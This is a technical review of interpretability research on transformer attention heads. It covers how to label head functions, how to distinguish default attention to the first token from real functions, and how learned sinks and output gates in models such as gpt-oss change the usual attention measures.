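Guo and colleagues found that they could zero head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B with little harm on Wikipedia articles, but not on code from GitHub. They plotted the head's attention on three randomly chosen samples of each kind. It attended to many different positions in the code, but its attention concentrated on the first token in the articles. A million tokens of Wikipedia might never activate this head, so the number of different kinds of document matters more than the number of tokens. If 5 percent of documents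 were code, an analyst would need 59 randomly chosen documents for a 95 percent chance of including at least one that was code.

Guo and colleagues report that many other heads also switch between kinds of text. They chose this one because its condition was easy to interpret. A label such as "code head" is provisional, though, because it only describes where the head is active. The comparison doesn't identify which tokens in the code activate the head or what it attends to there. It also covers only two kinds of text, so it can't rule out that tables or legal citations would activate the head too.

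### Heads that matter at a few positions

Even when the right text is present, a head may perform its function in only one or two rows of the attention pattern. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the model should infer that each answer is one too high and continue with 7. Gemma 2 9B does this 86 percent of the time after 16 examples.

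Ye and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on the off-by-one prompt and on a version with correct sums. They replaced a head's output in the off-by-one run with its output from the correct-sums run, let the change reach only a chosen part of the model, and measured how far the model's preference moved from 7 back to 6. Replacing the output of head 7 in layer 39 moved the preference 27 percent of the way.

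That head belongs to a group of six that Ye and colleagues call function induction heads. At the last equals sign, these heads attend to the answers in the earlier examples. They depend on earlier heads that attend from each of those answers to the equals sign just before it, much as an induction head depends on a previous-token head. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all six heads with those from the ordinary run, off-by-one accuracy fell from 86 percent to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

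Many heads in this circuit also attend to the BOS token, mostly at positions that don't matter to the task. A prompt with four examples has about 29 tokens, and the function induction heads affect the task mainly at the last one. If attention were averaged over all the rows, most of the average would come from the other 28, and some of these heads could look like ordinary sinks. Ye and colleagues interpret the attention to BOS as a no-op based on earlier studies, but they did not test this in these heads.

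### Heads named after one task

The same six heads would also be easy to name too narrowly. They contribute to off-by-two addition, addition in base 8, a Caesar cipher that shifts each letter by two, and multiple-choice questions where the examples shift every answer by one letter. Replacing their outputs reduced accuracy to 36 percent on the cipher and 12 percent on the shifted questions. Also replacing the outputs of three more heads, which had small effects on the addition task, brought both accuracies close to zero. These three may specialize in letters, which would explain why their effects on addition didn't predict their effects on the letter tasks.

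The function induction heads also act on ordinary sums, where together they raise the prediction of the correct answer and lower that of the number below it. "Off-by-one head" is therefore too narrow a name. "Function induction head" may be too broad, since all the tasks that Ye and colleagues tested involve some kind of shift.

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to find such mismatches by showing a head's behavior on a wide range of text. For example, the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends between newlines, but it also links the two parts of a split year and the pieces of a long word. These three behaviors cover most of the examples they saw.

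#### How clustering separated three behaviors

A head that responds to three kinds of token pair may have only one function, because it might represent all three in the same way. To test this, Luger and colleagues collected the query, key and output vectors for the token pairs that gave the largest head output. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to each of the three sets of vectors. In all three sets, the years, split words and newlines formed separate clusters. The researchers had assigned the pairs to behaviors by simple rules about the tokens, such as a key of "1" directly before a three-digit number, so the agreement between the rules and the clusters is evidence that the head represents the three kinds of pair differently.

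The PCA evidence for three behaviors is not conclusive, and Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a way to generate hypotheses. Vectors can form clusters along directions that don't affect the attention scores, and behaviors that differ only along minor directions can appear as one cluster. A stronger test would be to build three heads that each perform one of the behaviors and check that together they reproduce the original, which nobody has done for this head. The method also starts from the largest outputs, so it is likely to miss default attention to a token with a short value vector. The absence of a fourth cluster therefore doesn't mean that the head has no default.

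A head can perform several functions that later layers can distinguish, because its output can vary in many dimensions. The head can write information about years in one direction and line width in another. A single MLP neuron cannot do this, since it always writes in the same direction.

Researchers can identify a head's behavior without knowing exactly what triggers it. The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 the same way, and the examples suggested that the head handles all of them. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff.

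#### One broad function

Another head was called an "answer selection head" because it attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. But none of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. For this head, PCA produced one continuous cloud each for queries, keys and outputs.

Luger and colleagues split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognizable properties of the text. In a multiple-choice question, a feature for being about to give the answer matched a feature for the correct option. Entirely different features matched in a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers, but they were related in the same way. The key-side feature marked some content as relevant, the query-side feature marked that the model was about to produce such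 content, and the OV circuit copied it. The features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. For the line-width head's year behavior, by contrast, the features most strongly connected to a year feature were all about years.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has a single broad function, helping the model repeat something from the context by identifying what the model is about to mention. They checked only a handful of examples, and their description is so loose that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. A head that selects answers, labels and speakers could have one general function or many similar ones.

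A precise description can fit too little of what a head does. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences stating that five cities are all in a certain country, although one of them is not. In 98 percent of these sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's weights explain this. In the residual stream, a country's vector has an average cosine similarity of 0.17 with those of its own cities. The head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47, while the similarity to foreign cities is about zero. The mechanism is well established, but many of the head's examples from ordinary text don't clearly fit it, so the name "odd-one-out head" would describe the written sentences better than the head itself.

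### One function in several heads

Naming heads also assumes that a function belongs to one head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studies a model in which head 1 of layer 1 looks like the standard previous-token head, but many other heads also put substantial attention on the previous token. The study split the weight matrices into smaller parts and found that one query part and one key part in that layer together produce this attention. An ablation there removed the attention to recent tokens from every head that had shown a moderate or strong amount of it. The same mechanism therefore operates across several heads, and "the previous-token head" refers only to its clearest instance.

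Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found less direct evidence for the same idea in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a model with 100,000 features to imitate the attention layers of an 18-layer transformer, and let each feature combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. They consider this moderate evidence that functions spread across heads.

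An analyst can also see specialization where there is none. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for the circuits that copy a token from an earlier repetition, where a circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces a behavior. Searches on rare and common tokens gave different circuits, but so did repeated searches on tokens of the same frequency. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. So an analyst who finds a head only in the circuit for rare words should still test it on common words before calling it a rare-word copying head.

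### Telling a default from a second function

A head that attends to apostrophes at some positions and to BOS at others has one function and a default. BOS is the default because the head attends there whenever its trigger is absent, whatever else the text contains, and its output there is small or constant. A second function has its own trigger, such as the year in the line-width head, and an output that depends on that trigger.

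To measure this, let *D* be the positions without a trigger, *T* the positions with one, and $\bar{o}_D$ the head's average output over *D*. Then compute

$$\text{size} = \frac{\text{mean}_{i \in D}\,\lVert o_i\rVert}{\text{mean}_{i \in T}\,\lVert o_i\rVert}, \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{\text{mean}_{i \in D}\,\lVert o_i - \bar{o}_D\rVert^2}{\text{mean}_{i \in D}\,\lVert o_i\rVert^2}$$

If a head always writes 2 units in the same direction at rest and 5 units at its trigger, the size is 0.4 and the spread is zero, so its default output is constant but not small. When the size is close to zero, the spread hardly matters because the output is negligible. A large size and a large spread suggest a second function or a default to the current token.

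A constant output is not enough to identify a default. The apostrophe head writes nearly the same vector every time it finds its trigger, so its output is about as constant when it is active as when it is idle. For this head, the evidence for a default is that the BOS value vector is short and that BOS gets the attention wherever the head does not find its trigger.

Luger and colleagues ask how often heads implement the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B". B is a default if attending to it contributes little or only a constant. If B supplies useful content, the head has two functions, with A taking priority. An analyst can check for the rule by blocking attention to A and seeing whether the attention moves to B, and can then use the size and spread of B's contribution to decide which case applies. Luger and colleagues don't report where the line-width head attends when there is no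 year, split word or newline.

#### Borderline cases

Some heads attend mainly to the default positions and still affect the answer. In the off-by-one circuit of Gemma 2 9B, Ye and colleagues found four heads in the last two layers that attend mainly to the current token and BOS. They took these heads' outputs from off-by-one prompts and added them to runs where the model should repeat a number. Together, the outputs favored that number and suppressed the next one up, which is the opposite of what the function induction heads do. Three of the heads lowered the predictions of other numbers, and the fourth raised them.

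Attention to BOS alone could not produce such an effect, because BOS supplies the same vector for every sum. The relevant content must come from the current token, whose vector in the last layers already reflects the candidate answers. So the current token is probably a target for these heads rather than a default, and attention to BOS reduces the size of their output. Ye and colleagues call them consolidation heads because they seem to weigh the possible answers, but say their exact role is unclear.

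Another head, head 0 of layer 40, attends to the current token at equals signs in ordinary addition but not in off-by-one addition. Ye and colleagues suggest that this change weakens the model's support for the ordinary answer. If they are right, the head contributes by no longer attending to the current token. An analyst who had excluded the diagonal of the attention pattern would not see the change.

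A head that attends only to the current token is easier to classify. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small that always attend to the current token. If this holds even when tokens repeat, attention to the current token isn't a default, because these heads never attend anywhere else. Jermyn and colleagues modeled the output of the attention layer alone and still found some features that attend only to the current token, which suggests that heads do some computation on single tokens.

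Attention to an unimportant word can also look like a default. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head that responds to foreign cities put 0.87 of its attention on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase when it reached "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced this to 0.08, whereas a default would not have depended on which country the text named. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a", taken from the name of a Zambian charity, so the foreign-cities head was comparing two countries.

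The pseudo-counts that D'Angelo and colleagues studied are the hardest case, because attention to BOS is part of the head's function when there is a match and a default when there isn't.

### What a label should contain

A name such as "induction head" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. A fuller label gives the trigger, where the head attends and what it writes when the trigger is present, where it attends by default, the share of positions at which it does so, and the text used to test it. The table gives these details for one induction head and for the apostrophe head. The values for the induction head come from Yamagiwa and colleagues, Stolfo and colleagues, and Li, and those for the apostrophe head come from the two papers by Barbero and colleagues.

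| | Induction head | Apostrophe head |
|---|---|---|
| Model and head | GPT-2 small, layer 5, head 1 | Gemma 7B, a head in the first layer |
| Trigger | The current token has occurred before | An apostrophe directly before the current token |
| Where it attends | The token after the earlier occurrence, with an average weight of 0.936 | That apostrophe, with a score of about 7, against about 2 for BOS |
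| What it writes | Among other things, a signal that raises the average activation of an entropy neuron from about 4 to about 9 | The apostrophe's value, which is the longest in the example |
| Default position | BOS | BOS, which has the shortest value in the example |
| Share of positions at default | No figure; BOS gets 79 to 97 percent of the attention on ordinary text, in three heads including this one | No figure |
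| Text tested | Repeated random tokens, repeated web text, 128-token excerpts | A short text with three apostrophes |

There is no figure for the share of positions at which either head is at its default. The induction head's average BOS share can't replace that figure, because a head that switches in and out of its default can have the same average as one that doesn't. The apostrophe head's label rests on much less text than the induction head's, and nobody has measured how the apostrophe head affects the model's predictions. The tests behind the table also did not measure how strongly the induction head copies the attended token.

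The share at default should be reported with the text it was measured on. For the apostrophe head, it would probably be lower in dialogue, which has many contractions, than in a technical manual. The label should also include the model's name. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning changes attention behavior little or not at all, so a label for a base model may still hold for its fine-tuned versions. They also found that larger models in the same family can behave differently.

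The label for a head with several functions needs a separate trigger, target and output for each function, and one default for the whole head. The published results give three triggers and three targets for the line-width head, but no default. The default of the code head in Llama 2 7B is clear, but its label would lack a target in code, which is still unknown.

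## Models with attention gates or learned sinks

An ordinary softmax head has to attend to some token even when nothing matches. In newer designs, a learned sink lets a head withhold attention from every token, or an output gate lets it attend as usual and then shrink its output to almost nothing. An idle head in such a model may not attend heavily to the BOS token, so an analyst needs other evidence that it is idle.

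### A learned sink in the denominator

OpenAI uses a learned sink in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned term in the denominator of its softmax. If *b* is the learned number, the attention weights are

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

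The number *b* acts as the score of an extra position that has no value vector. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to Miller's 2023 proposal to add 1 to the denominator, which is the same as fixing *b* at 0.

The table shows one row of an invented head with *b* = 6, at a position where 50 tokens are visible. Tokens that don't match score 0.

| Best match | Weight on the match | Weight on all other tokens | Sum | Missing |
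|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Score of 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Score of 10 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

When nothing matches, the weights on the 50 tokens add up to only 0.11. In an ordinary head, a BOS token with a score of 6 would have received the missing 0.89, but here no column of the attention pattern shows it.

The missing sum measures how idle the head is because a learned sink is equivalent to an ordinary softmax followed by a gate, as *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves. If $r_i$ is the sum of the row and $\alpha^{\text{ord}}_{ij}$ are the weights without the sink, then

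$$\alpha_{ij} = r_i\, \alpha^{\text{ord}}_{ij}, \qquad r_i = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il}) - b\Big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid. The head therefore writes $r_i$ times what it would have written without the sink, or 11 percent of it in the table's first row. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives an implicit gate for ordinary attention too. There, the attention that the BOS token leaves over plays the part of $r_i$, as long as the BOS value is close to zero.

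An analyst should not rescale these rows to sum to 1. In the first row, rescaling would turn 50 weights of 0.002 into 50 weights of 0.02, and the idle head would look like one that spreads its attention evenly.

With a learned sink, the overall level of the scores also matters. In an ordinary softmax, adding the same amount to every score in a row changes nothing. *Heads of Security* (2026), which adds trainable gates to gpt-oss, points out that it does change the weights if the sink's score stays the same. Adding 2 to all 50 scores in the first row would raise the sum of their attention weights from 0.11 to 0.48. An analyst who breaks scores into parts therefore can't ignore a part that all tokens share.

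In long texts, the missing sum shrinks for the same reason as the BOS share, even when nothing matches. This is less of a problem in alternate layers of gpt-oss, where a head can attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. If all 128 tokens score 0, the missing sum is still 0.76. Once the text is longer than 128 tokens, heads in these layers can no longer attend to the BOS token, but the learned sink remains available.

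Hugging Face's code for gpt-oss appends *b* to each row of scores, applies the softmax and then drops the extra column. The plain ("eager") version of the attention function returns the remaining weights, so an analyst can easily find the missing sum by subtracting their total from 1. Hugging Face's documentation page *gpt oss* warns that SDPA, a common fast attention function, doesn't support the learned sinks.

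### Heads that still use the first token

A learned sink does not always replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot model with 10 billion parameters and a learned sink like that of gpt-oss. In some heads, the learned sink absorbed most of the attention that had no better target. In others it received little, and the first token remained the dominant sink. The learned sink did not consistently improve the model's predictions on agent tasks, so the company, MiniMax, left it out of the final design.

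*Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) compared several designs in models with 340 million parameters. The table shows the share of heads that put more than 0.3 of their attention on the first token.

| Design | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 34.9 percent |
| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | 16.4 percent |
| Learned sink | 8.8 percent |
| Output gate | 2.0 percent |
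| Softpick | 0.0 percent |

The models in this comparison trained for only 10,000 steps. In a separate run of 100,000 steps, the share for ordinary softmax reached 63 percent, so some of the other shares might also grow with more training. Softpick stayed at zero in the longer run. It subtracts 1 from each exponential and sets negative results to zero, so a head whose scores are all negative gives every token a weight of exactly zero. One head had a blank pattern on one text and attended to a few specific tokens on two others. Blank patterns make it easy to see when a head is inactive, but at 1.8 billion parameters the softpick model did worse than the ordinary one on every test.

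Heads may keep using the first token because *b* is the same at every position, which *Affine-Scaled Attention* criticizes as a limitation. The BOS token's score depends on the query, so a head can raise it at some positions and lower it at others. The extra key that Gu and colleagues added also had a query-dependent score, and in their models the first token was no longer a sink at all. Their models were much smaller than MiniMax's, so this comparison is only suggestive.

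For a model with learned sinks, an analyst should report both the amount by which a head's attention weights on tokens fall short of 1 and the share of attention on BOS. If the BOS value vector is short, these two amounts together measure how much of the head's attention is idle.

### A gate on the output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, keep the ordinary softmax and multiply the head's output by a gate:

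$$o'_i = G_i \odot o_i, \qquad G_i = \sigma(W_G\, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the current position's residual-stream vector after normalization, $W_G$ is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate has either one number for each dimension of the head's output or a single number for the whole head.

The attention weights still sum to 1, so the attention pattern doesn't show the gate's effect. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its attention on a matching name and has a gate of 0.02. It writes 0.018 of the name's value. Another head puts only 0.3 on the name but has a gate of 0.8, so it writes 0.24, about 13 times as much. Comparing only the patterns would wrongly suggest that the first head writes more of the name's value.

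When a head's gate is almost closed at a position, its attention pattern there may not reflect anything the head learned to do. The gradient of the loss with respect to an attention weight contains the gate as a factor. With the gate almost closed, the loss at that position hardly depends on where the head attends, so training does little to favor any target.

Qiu and colleagues tested several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. They trained the models on 400 billion tokens.

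| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7 percent |
| One number per output dimension | 0.116 | 4.8 percent |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3 percent |
| The same gate for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1 percent |
| A gate on the values of attended tokens | 0.221 | 29.7 percent |
| A learned gate that ignores the input | 0.335 | 36.4 percent |
| A gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1 percent |

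The last row is the most informative control. Its gate also multiplies the output but cannot close, and almost all of the attention to the first token remains. The sink nearly disappears only when each head can close its own gate at particular positions. This is good evidence that heads in ordinary models attend to the first token in order to write little at those positions.

The gate also reduces what the heads write, much as the sink did. In the gated model, the average size of the entries in the heads' outputs was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which is close to the value in the ungated model. Measuring the output before the gate would therefore overstate what the heads write by a factor of about 14.

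### A small comparison from September 2026

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, did not reproduce the effect of gating in models with about a million parameters. Average attention to the first token was 31.6 percent without a gate and 26.1 percent with one. This 5.5-point difference could easily be noise, because three ungated models that differed only in their random initialization ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 percent.

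The gates in these models averaged 0.686, compared with 0.116 for Qiu and colleagues' best gate. The small models trained for only 1,500 steps and evidently had not learned to close their gates. The result is therefore weak evidence about large gated models, but it shows that an analyst should check the gate values rather than assume that a gated model has no sinks.

In Rizwan and colleagues' clearest result, ungated models put 4.9 percent of their attention on the first token when the training loss covered only the final answer, compared with 31.6 percent when it covered every position. Varre and colleagues also found almost no sinks when the loss ignored the unpredictable positions, whichever type of attention they used. But Ran-Milo kept the task the same and found sinks with softmax attention and not with ReLU attention, so the architecture matters too. Rizwan and colleagues therefore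 go too far in concluding that the training objective, not the architecture, produces the sink.

### Which open models use which design

The 2026 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists MiMo-V2-Flash alongside gpt-oss as a model with a learned number in each head's softmax denominator. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3 uses gated softmax attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the other 69. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary instead of comparing each query with every earlier key.

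| Model | Design | Where to look for idle heads |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash | Learned sink | Missing sum and BOS share |
| Kimi K3 | Output gate in 24 layers, linear attention in 69 | Gate values in the 24 layers |
| MiniMax-M3 | Softmax over selected blocks of tokens | BOS share |

The linear layers of Kimi K3 have no softmax weights, so an analyst can't compute a BOS share for them. Rizwan and colleagues set thresholds for testing the released model but have not yet reported on its sinks.

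In MiniMax's design, a separate part of each layer first selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens, always including the block that contains the current token. The head then attends only within those blocks. A weight of zero can therefore mean that the selection left a token out, even if the head would have given it a high score. Heads still develop first-token sinks, although the selection doesn't have to include the first block.

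### Which measures carry over

Most measures for ordinary heads still work after small changes. The table summarizes them.

| Measure | With a learned sink | With an output gate |
|---|---|---|
| BOS and current-token shares | Add the missing sum | Add the average gate value |
| Rate of near-total default | Count queries where the missing sum plus BOS attention is at least 0.9 | Count queries where the output after the gate is close to zero |
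| Induction score | Use the weights without rescaling | Report the gate value at the same queries |
| Value-weighted attention | No change | Apply the gate to each value first |
| Output norm | No change | Measure after the gate |

The output norm needs the least adjustment and can be used to compare heads across both designs. For a gate with one number per dimension, it is also less likely to mislead than the average gate value. An average of 0.1 could mean that every dimension is nearly closed, or that a tenth of them are fully open and the rest closed, and the open ones may carry the important content.

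TransformerLens' "mul" score becomes misleading with a learned sink, even without exclusions, because attention that goes to the sink is missing from both the score's numerator and denominator. A head that gives 1 percent of its attention to its targets and the rest to the sink would score 1.0. The "abs" score still distinguishes this head from an ideal one.

Finding neurons that switch heads off also requires a different formula. Gurnee and colleagues' score uses the BOS key, but a learned sink has no key, and no neuron can change *b*. A neuron can still switch a head off by lowering the scores of the real tokens, so the analyst has to measure the neuron's effect on the row sum.

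Learned sinks also change which intervention reproduces a head's default. If a head's default attention goes entirely to a learned sink, its default output is exactly zero, so zeroing its output replaces BOS ablation. If some of that attention still goes to the first token, BOS ablation is still informative, but it no longer reproduces the whole default.

Blocking attention to a target works well with a learned sink, because most of the freed attention can go to the sink. In the table's last row, blocking the match would lower the row sum from 0.98 to about 0.11. Blocking can be more disruptive with an output gate. The gate depends on the current position's vector, so it stays open when the analyst blocks the target. Without a sink, the remaining weights still sum to 1, so the head writes irrelevant content at full strength. A useful comparison is closing the gate completely, which removes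 the head's output without adding anything.

None of these measures replaces an intervention. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* treats gating as another way to produce an approximate no-op and requires a causal test before calling any head's attention a no-op.

### Whether the current-token default shrinks too

Nobody appears to have measured whether these designs also reduce default attention to the current token. Qiu et al., Zuhri et al., and Lai et al. report attention to the first token but no comparable figure for the current token.

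Models with attention gates or learned sinks may or may not attend less to the current token. A head that attends to the current token only to avoid mixing in other tokens no longer needs to if it can withhold its attention or close its gate. But some heads write a useful transformation of the current token, and they still need to attend to it.

A gate could even increase the current token's share of attention. Gating removed about 42 percentage points of attention from the first token, which had to go to other tokens. Some of it may have moved to the current token at positions where the gate is closed and the choice of target makes little difference. Researchers could test this by comparing matching models with and without gates, and measuring attention to the current token separately where the gate is open and where it is closed.
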